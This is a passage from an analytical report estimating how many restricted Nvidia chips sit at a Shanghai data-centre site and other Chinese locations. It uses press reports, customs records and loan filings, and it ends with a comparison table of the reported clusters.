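| Shanghai Kezhan | 32 servers with H200s, apparently from Gigabyte | 256 |
| Shanghai Kezhan | One GB200 "server" | 4 to 72 |
| Shanghai Shuoyao | One GB300 NVL72 rack | 72 |
| **Total** | | **924 to 992** |

The GB200 entry is uncertain because "server" could mean one tray with four GPUs or a whole rack. Company names also differ between accounts. Engadget attributes the Supermicro and Dell servers to Shanghai Longteng Intelligent Computing, but Bloomberg's second report attributes them to Shanghai Longjie. A New York Times investigation, carried by The Straits Times in December, names a recipient as Shanghai Longjie Yaoteng. The three names probably refer to one company, so counting them separately would inflate the total. Wuhu Century Longteng, which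 also appears in the New York Times report, is a different company in Anhui.

Shanghai Shuoyao advertised for engineers to work on H100s and H200s at an office complex about half a kilometre from the site, which is some evidence that the owners meant to use these chips. None of the filings described in the reports shows that the three companies' servers form one cluster, and combining them would be inefficient because the chips are of different types.

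Shanghai Kezhan may have had more hardware than it pledged. In May 2025 it received an $11 million shipment from Malaysia. The customs record lists the goods as storage chassis, but with the product code for computing servers and a price of about $264,000 each. Bloomberg points out that this price is far too high for a storage chassis but within the range for Hopper servers. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 machines. Some of them could be the 32 H200 servers in the table.

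### Whether the H800 servers were legal

The 22 Dell servers are the hardest to classify, because H800s were legal to ship to China until October 2023 and the published summaries do not give a shipping date. The servers first went to Aperia Cloud Services, an Nvidia partner in Singapore. EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026) reports that Bloomberg based this link on the Chinese filings and one person familiar with the purchase.

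The circumstances suggest that the servers were shipped after the rule change. A Chinese company that wanted H800s in the summer of 2023 could buy them directly and did not need a buyer in Singapore. Dell stopped doing business with Aperia in February 2025 over concerns about the deal, and Singapore's police announced fraud charges against three Aperia companies in July 2026. *Chinese Firm Founded by Alice Huang Acquired Smuggled Nvidia Chips* (Mohan, 2026) reports that the charges allege Aperia's officers lied to Dell, Supermicro and Asus between November 2023 and February 2025 about who would use their products. That whole period falls after the rule change. However, the police statement does not mention Nvidia chips, so it is not yet certain that the charges cover these servers. The servers were probably smuggled, but a purchase date could still show otherwise.

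### Leases for hundreds more servers

Separate records suggest a larger holding at the same site. Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) found up to 764 servers and computing modules listed in a credit registry run by China's central bank. Up to 512 are servers in five 2024 leasing arrangements by Century Litong, a server rental company. Four of the arrangements list equipment at the Shanghai site. The other 252 are modules that Wuhu Century Longteng pledged as collateral for a $70 million loan in April 2026, without disclosing their location.

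Reuters stresses that the records do not establish that these servers contained restricted chips, but one entry strongly suggests it. The entry lists 128 servers with 1,024 graphics processors and a computing power of "989 PFLOPs". An H100 does 989 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic, so a thousand of them do 989 petaFLOP/s. The H800 and H200 have the same speed, but 1,024 H20s would reach only about 152 petaFLOP/s. The servers therefore almost certainly held one of the three faster chips, all of which needed a licence by 2024. The declared value of up to $450,000 per server, or about $56,000 per chip, is also close to black-market prices. Older H800 stock remains a possible innocent explanation.

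The same records contain the best evidence that someone intended to build proper clusters. That lease covered 128 servers, almost the same number as in Nvidia's published design for a cluster of 1,016 H100s. Another deal, financed by an arm of the state-backed aerospace company AVIC, also covered 128 servers, at nearly the same price. An inventory for the Shanghai site lists more than 10,000 ConnectX-7 cards, the model DeepSeek used to connect its H800 servers. At one card per chip, 512 servers would need only 4,096 cards.

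The surplus of cards could mean that the site holds, or was meant to hold, about 10,000 chips. It could also include spares, cards for storage machines or stock for resale. The inventory, as Reuters describes it, does not show that anyone had plugged in the cards.

Adding up the records is also risky because a refinanced server can appear twice. Head Topics' *US Commerce Department Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026), a reprint of Reuters' account, explains that the dollar figures give the value of the assets in each financing arrangement, not necessarily of distinct purchases. If there is no overlap, and all 512 servers are at the site and hold eight chips each, the leases and the hardware Bloomberg found come to about 5,000 chips.

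Century Litong did not respond to Reuters. Tencent, which had announced a partnership to develop the site in 2020, said it had never owned or operated the site. Supermicro told the New York Times that it did no business with the companies linked to Alice Huang.

Loan filings are unusually good evidence that hardware exists, because a lender loses money if the collateral isn't real. They are weaker evidence that the hardware forms a single cluster, since a lender has no reason to care whether the servers are on the same network.

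### The plan for 800,000 servers

Chinese media have said the Shanghai site is designed for up to 800,000 servers. The 106 ordinary servers in Bloomberg's reports are about 0.01% of that, and the 512 leased ones are less than 0.1%.

The comparison is misleading because the target of 800,000 servers cannot refer to eight-GPU servers. With H100s, that many eight-GPU servers would hold 6.4 million chips and draw about 9,300 MW before cooling, roughly nine times the capacity of the largest data centre Epoch AI tracked in November 2026. Reuters puts the cost of the complex at $6.3 billion, which is less than $8,000 per planned server, whereas Century Litong's leased machines have a declared value of about $390,000 each. The target must either consist mostly of conventional servers or be a figure for publicity.

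The budget gives a more useful upper limit on the number of chips. If all $6.3 billion went on servers at Century Litong's prices, it would buy about 16,000 servers containing 129,000 chips. That would be a frontier-scale cluster, but much of the money would go on land, buildings and power. Bloomberg also reports that the construction plans call for more computing power per unit of energy than Huawei's chips could easily deliver, so the developers probably planned to use Nvidia hardware. It is unknown how much of the site they have filled.

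### The reports compared

The final table compares the clusters in these reports with the 146,000 H100s needed to match Grok 4's training run in 100 days. It also includes Megaspeed's unaccounted-for chips, the B300s that appeared on China Telecom addresses, and the nearly 400 servers that the New York Times traced to three Chinese companies.

| Report | H100-equivalents | Share of 146,000 | Stage | One cluster? | Evidence |
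|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 39 projects in Xinjiang and Qinghai | 115,000 | 79% | Planned; at least seven under way in June 2025 | No, many sites | Good for the plans, none for the chips |
| Yiwu complex alone | 80,500 | 55% | Planned | Unclear | As above |
| Megaspeed's missing chips | 111,000 | 76% | Location unknown | Unknown | Weak: a gap in an inventory |
| DeepSeek's Hoppers | 24,500 | 17% | Reportedly in use | Very unlikely | Weak: no source, and mostly legal chips |
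| DeepSeek's Blackwells, if 5,000 | 11,400 | 8% | Reportedly in use | Probably | Moderate: seven unnamed people, no documents |
| Century Litong's leases | Up to 4,100 | 3% | Listed as leased | Perhaps groups of about 1,000 | Good for the servers, moderate for the chip type |
| Servers at three companies | About 3,500 | 2% | Delivered | No, three provinces | Strong: serial numbers |
| Sharetronic | About 2,500 | 2% | Sold to a subsidiary | Unknown | Good for the sale, unclear on the chips |
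| Yangtze River Delta Project, chips identified by model | 1,000 to 1,200 | Under 1% | Listed as installed | Unlikely | Fairly strong: loan filings |
| B300s on China Telecom addresses | About 70 | 0.05% | Running | Unknown | Strong that they ran, weak on where |

The rows overlap, so their sum is not meaningful. The Shanghai servers probably appear in at least two of them, for example.

The evidence is strongest for small holdings, partly because companies that borrow against a few dozen servers leave filings that list the serial numbers. One of China's largest internet companies could buy a much bigger cluster with its own cash and leave no such record.
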